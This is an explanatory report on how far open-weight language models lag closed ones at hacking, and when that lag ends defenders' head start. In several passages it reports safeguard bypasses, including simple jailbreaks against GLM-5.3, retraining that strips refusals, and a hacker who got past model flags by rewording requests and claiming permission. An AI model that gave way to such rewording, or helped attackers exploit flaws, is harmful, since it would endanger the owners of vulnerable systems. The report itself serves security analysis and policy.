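# When open AI models become capable enough for cyberattackers

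## The defenders' head start and how the lag is measured

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, can now find security flaws in software and write programs that exploit them. This helps both companies fixing their own products and criminals trying to break into them. So far, the strongest models have appeared first at companies that control who can use them, and since April 2026 some of these companies have given selected defenders early access. This head start lasts until attackers can get a capable enough model that no company controls. Downloadable models are the obvious candidates, and their hacking ability has trailed that of the strongest models by four to ten months. Defenders may have less time than that, depending on what the lag measures and what attackers need a model for.

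### Open-weight and closed models

A trained model consists mainly of its parameters, or weights, which are billions of numbers that determine how it responds to what a user types. An *open-weight model* is one whose weights anyone can download, change and run privately. A *closed model* is one whose weights stay with its developer, and users send it requests over the internet. Anthropic's Claude models and OpenAI's GPT models are closed. The GLM models of the Chinese company Z.ai, DeepSeek's V4-Pro and Moonshot AI's Kimi are open-weight.

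The difference matters for security because most safeguards depend on controlling access. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has tracked the hacking ability of AI models since 2023, explains why in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026. The developer of a closed model can monitor requests, run classifiers (automatic filters that catch dangerous requests), ban users, strengthen a safeguard after somebody defeats it, and withdraw the model. These measures work because every request passes through the developer's systems, whereas someone running downloaded weights on a private machine sends the developer nothing. The only safeguard left is the model's training to refuse certain requests, which a person who holds the weights can often undo with more training. AISI also credits open-weight models with benefits,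 including private hosting, low cost, and a stable base that no provider can change or switch off. That last benefit is also the danger, because nobody can recall the downloaded copies.

A developer's last chance to control a model is therefore before it publishes the weights. Z.ai seems to have taken this view when it announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026. It considered the model so capable at finding and exploiting flaws that it held the weights back for two weeks to test and strengthen the controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The delay achieved little, since simple techniques still got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, as Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026). The same techniques failed against safeguarded Claude models. Fasano, Fleischer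 and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, so the comparison deserves some caution. But AISI, which has no product to sell, also found that safeguards barely hindered its tests of the earlier GLM-5.2 and of V4-Pro.

### From a flaw to an attack

In late January 2026, researchers at Hacktron AI, using AI-assisted analysis, found a mistake in two products of BeyondTrust, whose software lets support staff operate computers remotely. A stranger without a password could run commands on a BeyondTrust server by sending the right requests. A mistake that allows something the system should forbid is called a *flaw*, or vulnerability. Until BeyondTrust learned of it, the flaw was a *zero-day*, so called because its maintainers had had no days to fix it.

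BeyondTrust fixed the copies it hosts for customers on 2 February and announced the fix publicly on 6 February, according to Rapid7, a security company. From then on the flaw was an *n-day*, a flaw that has been publicly disclosed or fixed but remains on systems where nobody has installed the fix. Customers who ran the software on their own machines had to update it by hand. About 8,500 of those installations were *internet-facing*, meaning that anyone on the internet could reach them, according to SecurityWeek's *BeyondTrust Vulnerability Targeted by Hackers Within 24 Hours of PoC Release*. The *patch gap* is the time between a fix becoming public and its arriving on users' systems. Customers of the hosted version had no patch gap, while for the others it lasted from 6 February until an administrator installed the update.

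On 10 February somebody posted attack code on the software-sharing site GitHub. By the following day GreyNoise, a company that monitors internet traffic for suspicious activity, had recorded probes for vulnerable BeyondTrust servers. Cal-CSIC, California's state cybersecurity centre, then confirmed real attacks in its advisory *BeyondTrust OS Command Injection Vulnerability*.

SecurityWeek and GreyNoise both used "proof of concept" loosely for the posted code, which was a working *exploit*, meaning that it used the flaw to do something the server should have forbidden. *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) separates the two terms and reserves *proof of concept* for an input that triggers the flaw, usually crashing the program. Such an input shows that someone has found the flaw and can trigger it on demand, but it gives no control over the machine.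 This stricter sense is more useful for judging AI models, because many that can produce the crash cannot get any further.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic reported a jump in AI's ability to take that last step, from crash to control, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. It said it did not plan to make the model generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had already found thousands of zero-days, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that would have let an attacker remotely crash any machine running it. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model's predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, could also find flaws but almost never wrote a working exploit unaided,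 whereas Mythos Preview often did. Anthropic had not set out to train this ability. It came from general improvements in coding and reasoning, so there was good reason to expect it soon in other developers' models.

So Anthropic gave the model to defenders first, through Project Glasswing. The launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software received access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. In June it invited about 150 more organisations (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). OpenAI runs a comparable programme called Daybreak.

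The case for a *head start*, a period in which defenders can use an ability that attackers cannot yet use freely, rests partly on a precedent. When programmers first built fuzzers, tools that feed software random input until something breaks, people worried that attackers would benefit. Carlini and colleagues concede that attackers did, but note that fuzzers became a standard defensive tool. They expect the same of language models in the long run, but worry about the period before then, when many old flaws remain and suddenly become cheap to exploit. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview so that defenders could start securing the most important systems before similar models became broadly available. In a follow-up of 22 May, *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026), it added that no company, itself included, yet had safeguards strong enough to release such a model safely.

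Defenders need months because dealing with a flaw now takes longer than finding it. Someone must confirm that the flaw is real, report it and write a fix, and then every user must install the fix. Some volunteer maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down its reports because they could not keep up. Under its disclosure rules, Anthropic committed to publishing a flaw's details within 135 days (90 plus 45) of reporting it. A flaw reported on the day of the Glasswing announcement could have stayed confidential until 20 August 2026. Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3 that month.

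In September, Fasano and colleagues treated that release as the event Glasswing had been preparing for, writing that comparable models "have now arrived". Whether GLM-5.3 is comparable to Mythos Preview depends on the measure.

### Counting the months

The *lag* is the time between a closed model reaching some level of ability and an open-weight model reaching it. To estimate it, a tester gives both kinds of model the same tasks and finds the first closed model that did as well as the open-weight model. If the open-weight model came out on date *t* with score *s*, and a closed model first scored *s* on date *c*(*s*), the lag is *t* − *c*(*s*). Matching one particular earlier closed model in this way is called a *snapshot match*. *Parity* would mean equalling the best closed model of the same date, a lag of zero.

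AISI's July study is the cleanest example. Each of its narrow tasks tests one skill, such as web exploitation, cryptography, or reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). To compare newer models with older ones, the study used 70 of these tasks, grouped by the experience typically needed to solve them. Eighteen suit someone technical with little security experience, 25 an apprentice with one to three years in the field, 19 a practitioner with three to ten, and 8 an expert with more than ten. Each model got five attempts per task, with a cap on how much text it could process per attempt.

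GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well at all four difficulty levels as Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. In simulated network intrusions, GLM-5.2 was nearly seven months behind, so AISI puts the overall lag at 4 to 7 months. Its internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025 had found a lag of 6 to 10 months. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) independently found that GLM-5.2's hacking ability matched that of Opus 4.6, so the four-month figure for that model does not depend only on AISI's choice of tasks.

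Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, measures the lag differently, using an index called the Cyber ECI that combines published results from many benchmarks into a single score per model. The first version, described in Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), used about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test the building of exploits. In October 2026 the best open-weight model on the index was GLM-5.3. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, put it level with where the closed frontier (the most capable closed models of a given date) had been 6 to 7 months earlier. In the newsletter *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) give GLM-5.3 a score of 160, compared with 157 for GPT-5.4, released in March, and 162 for GPT-5.5, released in April. Mythos Preview scored 165, and the leading closed models of October scored 171.

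AISI puts the gap nearer four months and Epoch nearer seven, but much of the difference comes from how they count. AISI counts from one release to the other. Epoch's figure fits only if one counts back from October, when it published, to the closed models of March and April. GLM-5.3 came out in August, so the same scores give a lag of four to five months from release to release. The release-to-release figure measures how long an ability took to become freely available. The other measures how long ago closed models first had the ability that is freely available today, so it grows daily until the next strong open-weight model appears, when it drops. The two sources are also not fully independent, because Epoch's original index included AISI's narrow tasks and simulated networks among its benchmarks.

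### Limits of a figure in months

The lag also depends on which ability is measured. CAISI matched GLM-5.2's overall ability to that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, which puts the model six months behind in general but only four months behind at hacking. Epoch found a shorter lag for general ability than for cyber. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) reports an average of four months on Epoch's general index. Lyptus Research, which rates models by how long a task would take a human, put open models about 5.7 months behind on offensive security work, as The Decoder reported. The estimates are close, so half a year is a fair rough summary, and differences of a month or two don't mean much.

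A more serious problem is that each figure averages very different kinds of tasks. When NIST, the US standards agency to which CAISI belongs, had Moonshot's Kimi K3 attempt 41 exploit-building tasks, the model never reached the most severe outcome, running code of its own choosing on the target. The most capable models did so in about 20. A lag in months means little for that outcome, because Kimi K3 could not achieve it at all, while an open-weight model may match the leaders on easier tasks in the same field. Epoch's index barely covers finding flaws, as opposed to exploiting them. As of June, Epoch knew of no flaw-finding benchmark that the best models had not already saturated.

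AISI did not tune its set-up to get the best out of the open-weight models and thinks it slightly underestimated them as a result. An attacker with a single goal and plenty of time might do better. It is hard to know how much better, but a Lyptus test gives some indication. When Lyptus gave GPT-5.3-Codex a budget of ten million tokens (the fragments of words in which models read and write) instead of two million, the length of task the model could handle rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5. Lyptus estimates that this length doubles about every 5.7 months as models improve, so the larger budget was equivalent to about ten months of progress, more than the whole lag between open and closed models. The result concerns a closed model and may not carry over exactly, but an attacker willing to pay for longer runs could plausibly get more from an open-weight model than its ranking suggests.

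A past lag also doesn't predict the next one very well. AISI warned in July that its result could not show whether open-weight models would repeat the leap made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Epoch estimated that Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the earlier trend. Adding the usual lag of 4 to 7 months gives an expected date for an open-weight equivalent of between March and June 2027. At least by one measure, it came sooner. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported in December that an open-weight model whose weights came out in November had matched Mythos 5, the slightly stronger successor to Mythos Preview, on three simulated networks. Epoch gave a range of 3 to 13 months for the leap, and only the very bottom of that range is consistent with a November release.

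Anthropic and Epoch can both be right about GLM-5.3. The model scored five points below Mythos Preview on Epoch's index, though Epoch cautions that some scores rest on only a few tests. It could still build complete exploits by itself, the ability that had worried Anthropic in April. Neither the score nor the lag shows which attacks such a model makes possible. The same lag of several months applied to attacks that needed very different amounts of help from a model. In the BeyondTrust case, the exploit was already on GitHub, so an attacker needed little help from any model to use it against one of the 8,500 exposed servers. Judging by NIST's evidence, an attacker who used Kimi K3 to try to turn an unknown flaw in a modern web browser into control of the machine would have failed.

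## The argument that enough ability, not equal ability, ends the head start

A forecast that open-weight models will "catch up" in a given number of months doesn't specify the level of ability they must reach. That level is different for an attacker with a ready-made BeyondTrust exploit and one trying to break a modern browser.

At least three events could end a head start. Open-weight models could reach parity with the best closed models. They could match a model that a developer withheld, such as Mythos Preview, while newer closed models stay ahead (a *snapshot match*). Or they could cross a *sufficiency threshold*, the lowest level of ability at which a model makes a given attack worthwhile for a given attacker. Parity is hard to reach because the best closed models keep improving. A snapshot match has a fixed target, but that target depends on which model a company happened to withhold,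 not necessarily on what any attacker wants to do. A sufficiency threshold may be far below the withheld model's ability or above that of every existing model.

### What the forecasts assume

AISI called the lag between closed and open-weight models a "preparation time", in which defenders with access to the best closed models can act before "today's frontier cyber capabilities" become available without the same safeguards. The word "today's" suggests that AISI was thinking of the time open-weight models take to match a particular closed model. On this view, each new closed model begins its own preparation time, which ends when an open-weight model equals it.

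At a conference in June 2026, Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, warned that advanced hacking abilities could reach open-weight models within 7 to 10 months, according to Converge Digest's *Anthropic* (2026). The article also gives 7 to 10 months as Anthropic's estimate of the current lag. Clinton's warning, counted from the speech, gives a date between January and April 2027, while the lag, counted from the announcement of Mythos Preview, gives one between November 2026 and February 2027. Clinton also predicted a "permanent defender advantage", because software companies would use AI to find and fix flaws before their products reached customers. That prediction is easiest to believe if attackers' models never catch up with the companies' models.

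Other forecasts of a match with Mythos Preview differed by more than a year. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, expected rival companies to have similar models within a few months and Chinese open-weight models to follow "a year to a year and a half later", according to Washington Technology's *World needs to 'get ready' for more powerful AI, Anthropic co-founder says* (2026). That suggests a date between mid-2027 and early 2028. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), forecast a match by November 2026, based on an estimate that Chinese models trailed American ones by seven months in general ability.

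IAPS came closest, since the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched Mythos 5, came out in November. Matching Mythos 5 did not amount to parity, because that model dated from June and, as AISI pointed out, was not Anthropic's most capable. Neither model completed the hardest of AISI's networks, so the match was not enough for an attacker who needed to get through a network like that one.

An open-weight model could match one version of Mythos Preview and still fall short of a later one. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the first version AISI tested completed a simulated corporate network in three of ten attempts, while a later version completed it in six of ten.

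Some writers thought that open models were already capable enough for attackers by the summer. Tom Uren (2026) wrote in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that "straightforward, workaday hacking does not require frontier models anymore." His example was a young man in Addis Ababa who used Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies. The security firm OALABS, which obtained a copy of the man's working files, found that he often gave only vague instructions and let the model work out the rest. Uren argued that the hacker could now get the same help from Qwen 3.6, a model he could run on his own machine.

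If that is right, freely available models are already capable enough for this kind of crime. The extrapolation is plausible, but Uren cites no test in which Qwen 3.6 did the same job. He also says that open-weight models help expert users and can't yet run fully automated campaigns on request, which is in some tension with an example about a hacker who was no expert. When he turns to policy, he is talking about a snapshot match, because he asks governments to prepare for a world in which everyone has a model like Mythos 5 on their desk.

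About a week after GLM-5.2 was released in June, Joshua Saxe, who writes about AI and security, described it in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* as the first open-weight model that people widely accepted as able to keep working by itself on a long task, an ability that Opus 4.5 had made familiar the previous November. He gave secrecy as much weight as ability. An attacker who used a closed model had to keep opening fake accounts, and the developer's logs could later expose the attacker's methods and targets. An attacker could run GLM-5.2 in a warehouse on eight H200s, Nvidia's data-centre chips, and no outsider would have a log.

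This is a claim about a threshold, but Saxe mixed it with reports that GLM-5.2 matched or nearly matched GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. AISI's tests support the threshold claim much better than they support near parity. In the simulated corporate network, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, the level Saxe cared about, and then stalled, while GPT-5.5 completed the whole network in three of ten attempts.

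Albert Ziegler, head of AI at XBOW, a company that uses AI to test software security, drew the distinction most explicitly. He had seen the results behind XBOW's *Mid-Year 2026 AI Model Security Research Report* (2026). He said in August that cheaper models weren't so much catching up with the frontier as "crossing a certain threshold" beyond which they offered net value at a lower price. He thought they had already crossed it from an attacker's perspective. His remarks appear in CyberScoop's *AI’s ‘middle class’ has gotten dramatically better at hacking*. The cheaper models he discussed included GLM-5.2 but also closed models such as Grok 4.5 and Opus 4.7, whose developers still control who uses them. A model that crosses Ziegler's threshold therefore ends the head start only if it is also out of anyone's control.

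### Where the argument comes from

The argument predates all of these models. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) starts with the falling cost of training. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test set, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and only $5 by 2021. The cost fell because chips performed more computation per dollar and better algorithms needed less computation.

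A developer who spends *i* on computing at time *t* can get performance *f*ₜ(*i*). As chips and algorithms improve, *f*ₜ rises for every level of spending. This makes a given performance cheaper, which Pilz and colleagues call the *access effect*, and lets a given budget buy more performance, which they call the *performance effect*. If an ability X, such as exploiting security flaws, appears once performance reaches *p*, a developer spending *i* can build a model with X from the first date on which *f*ₜ(*i*) ≥ *p*. The biggest spenders reach that point first, then smaller companies, and eventually individuals. By then, the performance effect has given the biggest spenders still higher performance, and perhaps another dangerous ability. They can therefore stay ahead indefinitely while X spreads to everyone.

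In the simplest version of this model, people can use only AI systems they have trained themselves, so most criminals would have to wait a long time. Pilz and colleagues then relax this assumption. When a large developer publishes its weights, everyone else skips the cost of training, and the ability spreads at once and irreversibly. They also anticipated the thinking behind Project Glasswing. They wrote that defensive measures depend on the time between a leading developer discovering a harmful ability and malicious users getting it, and that advanced models could find vulnerabilities before weaker ones exploit them.

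Heim also co-wrote *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), which argues that controlling which AI systems exist and how they spread becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows. Such control, it argues, also blocks beneficial uses along with harmful ones. The paper concludes that society should also adapt to the abilities that do spread.

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls the gap between frontier models and widely available ones an *adaptation buffer*, because it gives people time to adapt. Her essay replies to Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who had proposed keeping dangerous models away from malicious users by securing chips and weights. Toner objects by distinguishing two kinds of policy target. A *frontier target* concerns the most advanced systems of the day,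 which take enormous resources to build, so a government can hope to keep track of them. A *fixed-capability target* concerns one level of ability, such as being able to help a novice hack the US power grid. Reaching that level soon becomes cheap, however expensive it is at first.

Toner compares this to a world in which the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. Inspectors could begin by watching enrichment plants, but they would eventually have to watch anyone who owned a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Restrictions on AI would likewise become more invasive and less effective. She still supports delaying the spread of dangerous abilities for a while, since a delay lengthens the buffer.

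A sufficiency threshold is a fixed-capability target seen from the attacker's side. Toner was mainly concerned with catastrophes, and each of her examples has one high threshold. Uren and Ziegler apply the same reasoning to everyday hacking, which includes attacks of every difficulty. Everyday hacking therefore has many thresholds, and some may be low enough that defenders never had much of a buffer.

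### The premises and their weak points

For any one attack, the argument has four premises:

1. The attack needs some fixed level of ability from a model.
2. Attackers gain nothing from ability beyond that level.
3. Open-weight models reach that level at a definite date.
4. After that date, withholding better models does not prevent the attack.

If these premises hold, the head start against that attack ends when an open-weight model becomes good enough for it, whatever closed models can do by then. Each premise is too simple, but most of the corrections narrow the argument without refuting it.

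An attack probably doesn't require a fixed level of model ability. A skilled attacker can make do with a weaker model than a novice can, and good tools help both. RAND, a research organisation, gave people hacking puzzles to solve with the best chatbots of August 2025. Both novices and technically trained people found the harder puzzles very difficult, even with eight hours. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* reports that people with no security expertise can now solve all of them using agents, which are models that run commands themselves instead of only giving advice. Models improved over the same period, so RAND's result doesn't isolate the effect of the tools. But IAPS notes that less capable models in purpose-built systems have outperformed more powerful ones, and that small models from as far back as late 2024 completed attacks on some simulated networks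 once researchers gave them suitable tools.

Saving the premise requires tying each threshold to an attacker, a set of tools and a date, as the definition of a sufficiency threshold partly does already. "Opus 4.5 level is enough" then means "enough for this person, with these tools, against this target". This makes the argument harder to use, because nobody can read such a threshold off a benchmark. It also allows a head start to end without any new model. Toner worried, for instance, that somebody would find a technique that suddenly made models already in circulation much better at hacking.

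Something other than ability may also hold an attacker back. Someone with a working browser exploit, for example, still has to get victims to visit a malicious page. Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter *Interconnects*, argued in the autumn that GLM-5.3 had passed the level of Mythos Preview and that little had visibly changed. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) explains that he was less confident by the end of October because serious new vulnerabilities were appearing rapidly. Neither position refutes the premise, since a sufficiently capable model removes one obstacle to an attack but others may still prevent it.

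Extra ability can still help attackers. A better model may need fewer attempts or less supervision, so the same person can attack more targets. *Offense at Scale*, by the security company Irregular, attributes much of today's protection to "attacker scarcity". In its example, a software company with 50 employees faces little risk of an expert intrusion because the few people capable of one have more valuable targets, not because the company is well defended. If better models do more of the expert's work, that protection weakens. Better models may also enable attacks that nobody could carry out before.

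The argument can accommodate most of these objections. An attack that no existing model can carry out has its own threshold, which open-weight models haven't crossed, so the head start against it continues. If a better model makes an old attack cheap enough to use on small companies, attacking small companies has a higher threshold than attacking large ones. The premise should therefore be only that ability beyond the threshold isn't *necessary* for that attack on that target. The weaker model is also often cheaper. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI calculated a cost of $15.17 per task for Opus 4.6 and $6.12 for GLM-5.2 at advertised prices, so an attacker could run GLM-5.2 twice for less than one run of Opus 4.6. Ziegler told CyberScoop that cheap models can "leapfrog" the frontier when they get more time on a problem, though half a year earlier they would have got lost on long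 tasks however much time they had.

The argument is strongest for static targets and weaker for actively defended ones. Pilz and colleagues distinguish tasks with a performance ceiling from contests. Reading handwritten digits has a ceiling, since programs have been over 99% accurate since the early 2000s and further improvement hardly matters. High-speed trading is a contest, because even a slightly faster trader takes the profit. Using a known flaw against a server that nobody has updated is more like reading digits. The server doesn't change while the attacker works, and a better model gains no more access than one that is just good enough to get in. Breaking into a network whose defenders are watching, perhaps with frontier models of their own, is more like trading. The level an attacker needs may rise as the defenders' models improve, so the distance to parity still matters, and an open-weight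 model that is always six months behind might never be good enough.

Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, published in April, bears on the "definite date" because it objected to treating the lag as constant and published weights as the whole ability. Lambert pointed out that a model also needs tools and expensive computing. He guessed that running one the size of Mythos might take around 100 Nvidia H100 chips and cost about $10,000 a day, but warned readers not to rely on the figure. He expected open-weight models to fall further behind in overall ability but was more optimistic about their keeping up in coding, which he thought could be the source of most hacking ability.

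These are good reasons to distrust any particular forecast, and the spread between Clark's and IAPS's dates is another. But the premise holds as long as there is such a date, even if nobody can predict it. The date will come earlier for attackers with more money. And an attack whose threshold is well below Mythos doesn't need a model the size of Mythos, as Saxe's eight chips illustrate. A decision by the leading open-weight developers to stop publishing would weaken the premise more. Z.ai held GLM-5.3 back for two weeks and could have held it back for good. If every developer withheld its models for good, open-weight models might not cross any new thresholds for years, but those already published would still be capable enough for the attacks whose thresholds they had crossed.

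The best argument for programmes like Glasswing is also an objection to the last premise, about withholding. Even after attackers get a sufficient model, defenders with a better one can look for the flaws that the attackers' model would find and fix them first. Toner had heard a version of this objection to her own view, that if "GPT-6-level" defence beats "GPT-5-level" hacking, then perhaps only the frontier matters. She replies that this defence works to some extent in some cases, and that it is one way to use an adaptation buffer. Her reply is fair, because a better model protects only those defenders who have used it and installed the resulting fixes.

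The objection also doesn't refute the premise. Defenders benefit from having the better model, and their fixes can work even if attackers have it too. Once an open-weight model is capable enough for an attack, keeping a better model from attackers doesn't stop that attack, though it may stop others. Saxe also complains that restricting Mythos kept it from many defenders, which would make the restriction harmful for any attack that open-weight models are already capable enough to carry out. How much weight this deserves depends on how many important attacks still require a more capable model, because the restriction still helps prevent those.

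Closed models can also fail to keep attackers out. According to Uren, over more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged the Addis Ababa hacker once and Opus 4.5 flagged him nine times. Each time he reworded the request, said he had permission, and carried on. Defenders had hardly any head start against attackers like him. An attacker who fears the developer's logs, like the one Saxe describes, has to wait for an open-weight model. The head start therefore ends when that model arrives at the latest, and for careless attackers it may have ended earlier.

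### A worked example

A simple hypothetical model shows how the lag and the threshold work together. Measure a model's ability by the length of the longest hacking task it can complete, in hours of a human expert's time. Suppose that the closed frontier stands at 20 hours today and doubles every 5 months, and that open-weight models are always 6 months behind. After *t* months, closed models can handle tasks of 20 × 2^(*t*/5) hours and open-weight models can handle tasks of 20 × 2^((*t* − 6)/5) hours. If an attack needs an ability of *S* hours, open-weight models reach it at month

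*t* = 6 + 5 log₂(*S*/20).

The logarithm is the number of doublings from today's frontier to *S*. It is negative when *S* is below 20 hours, and a negative *t* means the date has already passed.

| Ability the attack needs | Closed models reach it | Open-weight models reach it | Head start today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 11.6 months ago | 5.6 months ago | Over |
| 20 hours | Today | Month 6 | Just beginning |
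| 40 hours | Month 5 | Month 11 | Not yet begun |
| Parity with the frontier | – | Never | – |

Every window in the table is six months long because the lag is six months. The threshold for an attack determines when its window opens and closes, so someone who knows only the lag can't tell whether defenders have six months left or ran out of time six months ago.

Open-weight models never reach parity because their task length is always 2^(−6/5), or about 44%, of the frontier's. Today they can handle tasks of 8.7 hours, compared with 20 hours at the frontier. A year later, the figures are 46 and 106 hours. The difference has grown from about 11 hours to 60, but open-weight models have also crossed every threshold between 8.7 and 46 hours. The gap in hours can therefore widen while attackers gain dangerous new abilities.

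The assumed rates, including the six-month lag, are close to the measured ones. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of tasks frontier models could handle had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Lyptus's figure, reported in The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months*, is slightly longer, at 5.7 months. But actual progress at the frontier is much less regular than the formula, as the leap made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 shows.

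The assumed starting point of 20 hours has no such support. The longest of AISI's narrow tasks takes an expert 12 hours, and the best models solved nearly all of the long ones, so the tests could no longer precisely measure the limit of those models' ability. Task length is also an imperfect measure of ability, as AISI acknowledges, since some tasks that people do quickly are hard for models and some that people find hard are easy for them. AISI counts a model as able to do tasks of a given length when it succeeds 80% of the time. A criminal trying the same attack on thousands of servers could manage with a much lower success rate, and so would reach the threshold sooner.

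The example also shows why Toner starts her buffer when people can clearly foresee an ability, rather than when a capable closed model is released. Better forecasting therefore lengthens the buffer, as does slower proliferation. Closed models won't be able to carry out the 40-hour attack for another 5 months. Defenders have 11 months to prepare if they take the trend seriously today, but only 6 if they wait for a demonstration.

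Errors about the threshold do more harm than errors about the lag. If the true lag is 8 months instead of 6, every crossing comes 2 months later. If an attack needs only a quarter of the ability that defenders assumed, its crossing comes 10 months earlier, and defenders can easily misjudge an attack's difficulty by that much. If a larger budget improved an open-weight model by the same proportion as it improved GPT-5.3-Codex in the Lyptus test, every crossing in the example would come nearly 9 months earlier. The 20-hour attack, which seemed out of reach for another six months, would already have been possible for almost three.

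## What attackers need and when a model is worth using

In the worked example, each attack had a threshold in hours of expert work. Nobody has measured such thresholds for real attackers. But records of past break-ins show which methods already work, and research on attackers' costs helps explain why they ignore many possible attacks.

### How intrusions begin

Verizon, an American telecoms company, collects records of security incidents from almost a hundred organisations, including police forces, insurers and forensic firms. Its *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) covers the year to 31 October 2025 and focuses on breaches, which are incidents where data is confirmed to have reached someone unauthorised. According to Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026), attackers got in by exploiting a software flaw in 31% of breaches, excluding those that began with a mistake by staff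 or an insider misusing access. Abuse of login credentials, previously the most common way in, fell to 13% of the same set.

Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, investigates break-ins for the organisations that suffer them. Its *M-Trends 2026* (2026) draws on more than 500,000 hours of this work in 2025 and gives a similar share for exploits, 32% of the cases where investigators could tell how the attacker got in.

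| First step | Verizon, breaches | Mandiant, all cases | Mandiant, ransomware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting a software flaw | 31% | 32% | 27% |
| Deceiving someone | 22% | 17% | – |
| Using stolen credentials | 13% | 9% | 10% |
| Using another group's earlier break-in | – | 10% | 30% |
| Guessing passwords by brute force | – | – | 20% |

A dash means the source gives no separate figure. Verizon's 22% for deception combines phishing (16%) and pretexting (6%), in which the attacker wins someone's trust with an invented story. Mandiant's 17% combines phishing by phone (11%) and by email (6%). Verizon's 13% covers all abuse of credentials, not only stolen ones.

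Roughly a third of intrusions start with an exploit, and many of the others need none. In Mandiant's investigations of cloud services, attackers got in through phone phishing in 23% of cases and through exploits in 6%. A caller who persuades a help desk to reset an employee's password needs a convincing story and some facts about the employee. A language model might help with both, but AISI's tasks in web exploitation or reverse engineering don't measure that kind of help, and forecasts based on hacking benchmarks mostly leave it out.

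The close agreement between 31% and 32% doesn't establish that either figure holds for attacks in general, because neither source is a random sample. Mandiant sees the victims who call it in, and Verizon depends on what its contributors record. Among the industries Verizon describes in detail, the share for exploits varies from 20% in healthcare to 42% in retail. The shares also count only the first step of a breach. Passwork, a company that sells password managers, points out that credential abuse appears somewhere in 39% of the breaches in Verizon's data, three times the share that began with it. Both sources count only successful break-ins, so they don't measure how often attempts fail, which is what would matter most to an attacker choosing a method.

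They also don't divide the exploits between known flaws and zero-days. VulnCheck, a company that tracks exploited flaws, offers a rough substitute. *State of Exploitation 2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports that the company found 884 flaws for which the first evidence of exploitation appeared in 2025. Attackers had exploited 29% of them on or before the day they were published in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. This is a share of flaws rather than attacks, so a flaw used once against an embassy counts as much as one used against thousands of shops.

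Mandiant's cases suggest that zero-days matter more than their 29% share implies. The three flaws it saw most often in 2025, in business software from SAP, Oracle and Microsoft, were all zero-days when attackers first used them. At least four groups probably exploited the SAP flaw before a fix existed, and six more exploited it afterwards. Someone had to discover the flaw first, but later attackers had an easier job because they could start from a public fix or other people's work. One flaw can therefore have two sufficiency thresholds, a high one before disclosure and a lower one after it.

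### How long known flaws stay open

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue, a list of flaws that attackers are known to have used. It does so because attackers use only a small share of known flaws. *BOD 22-01*, the CISA directive that tells federal agencies to fix the listed flaws, cites historical data in which attackers had used less than 4% of all known vulnerabilities. For flaws disclosed in 2025, VulnCheck (2026) puts the share at barely 1%.

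Organisations still struggle to fix even this small selection. According to Verizon, they fully fixed 26% of the KEV flaws on their systems in 2025, down from 38% the year before, and the median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43. CyberScoop reports that these figures come from more than 13,000 organisations. The median organisation also had about 50% more KEV flaws to fix than the year before.

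Qualys, a security company that supplied Verizon with patching data, counts each affected machine separately, so one flaw on 500 machines is 500 instances (Abbasi, 2026, *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*). Four weeks after a flaw entered the KEV list, 35% of instances were still open, compared with 27% in 2024. About 9% had no fix expected. For the instances that Qualys's customers did close, the median time was 9 days, much less than Verizon's 43. This is probably because Verizon waits for the last affected machine, so a company that quickly updates 99 machines out of 100 has still not fully fixed the flaw.

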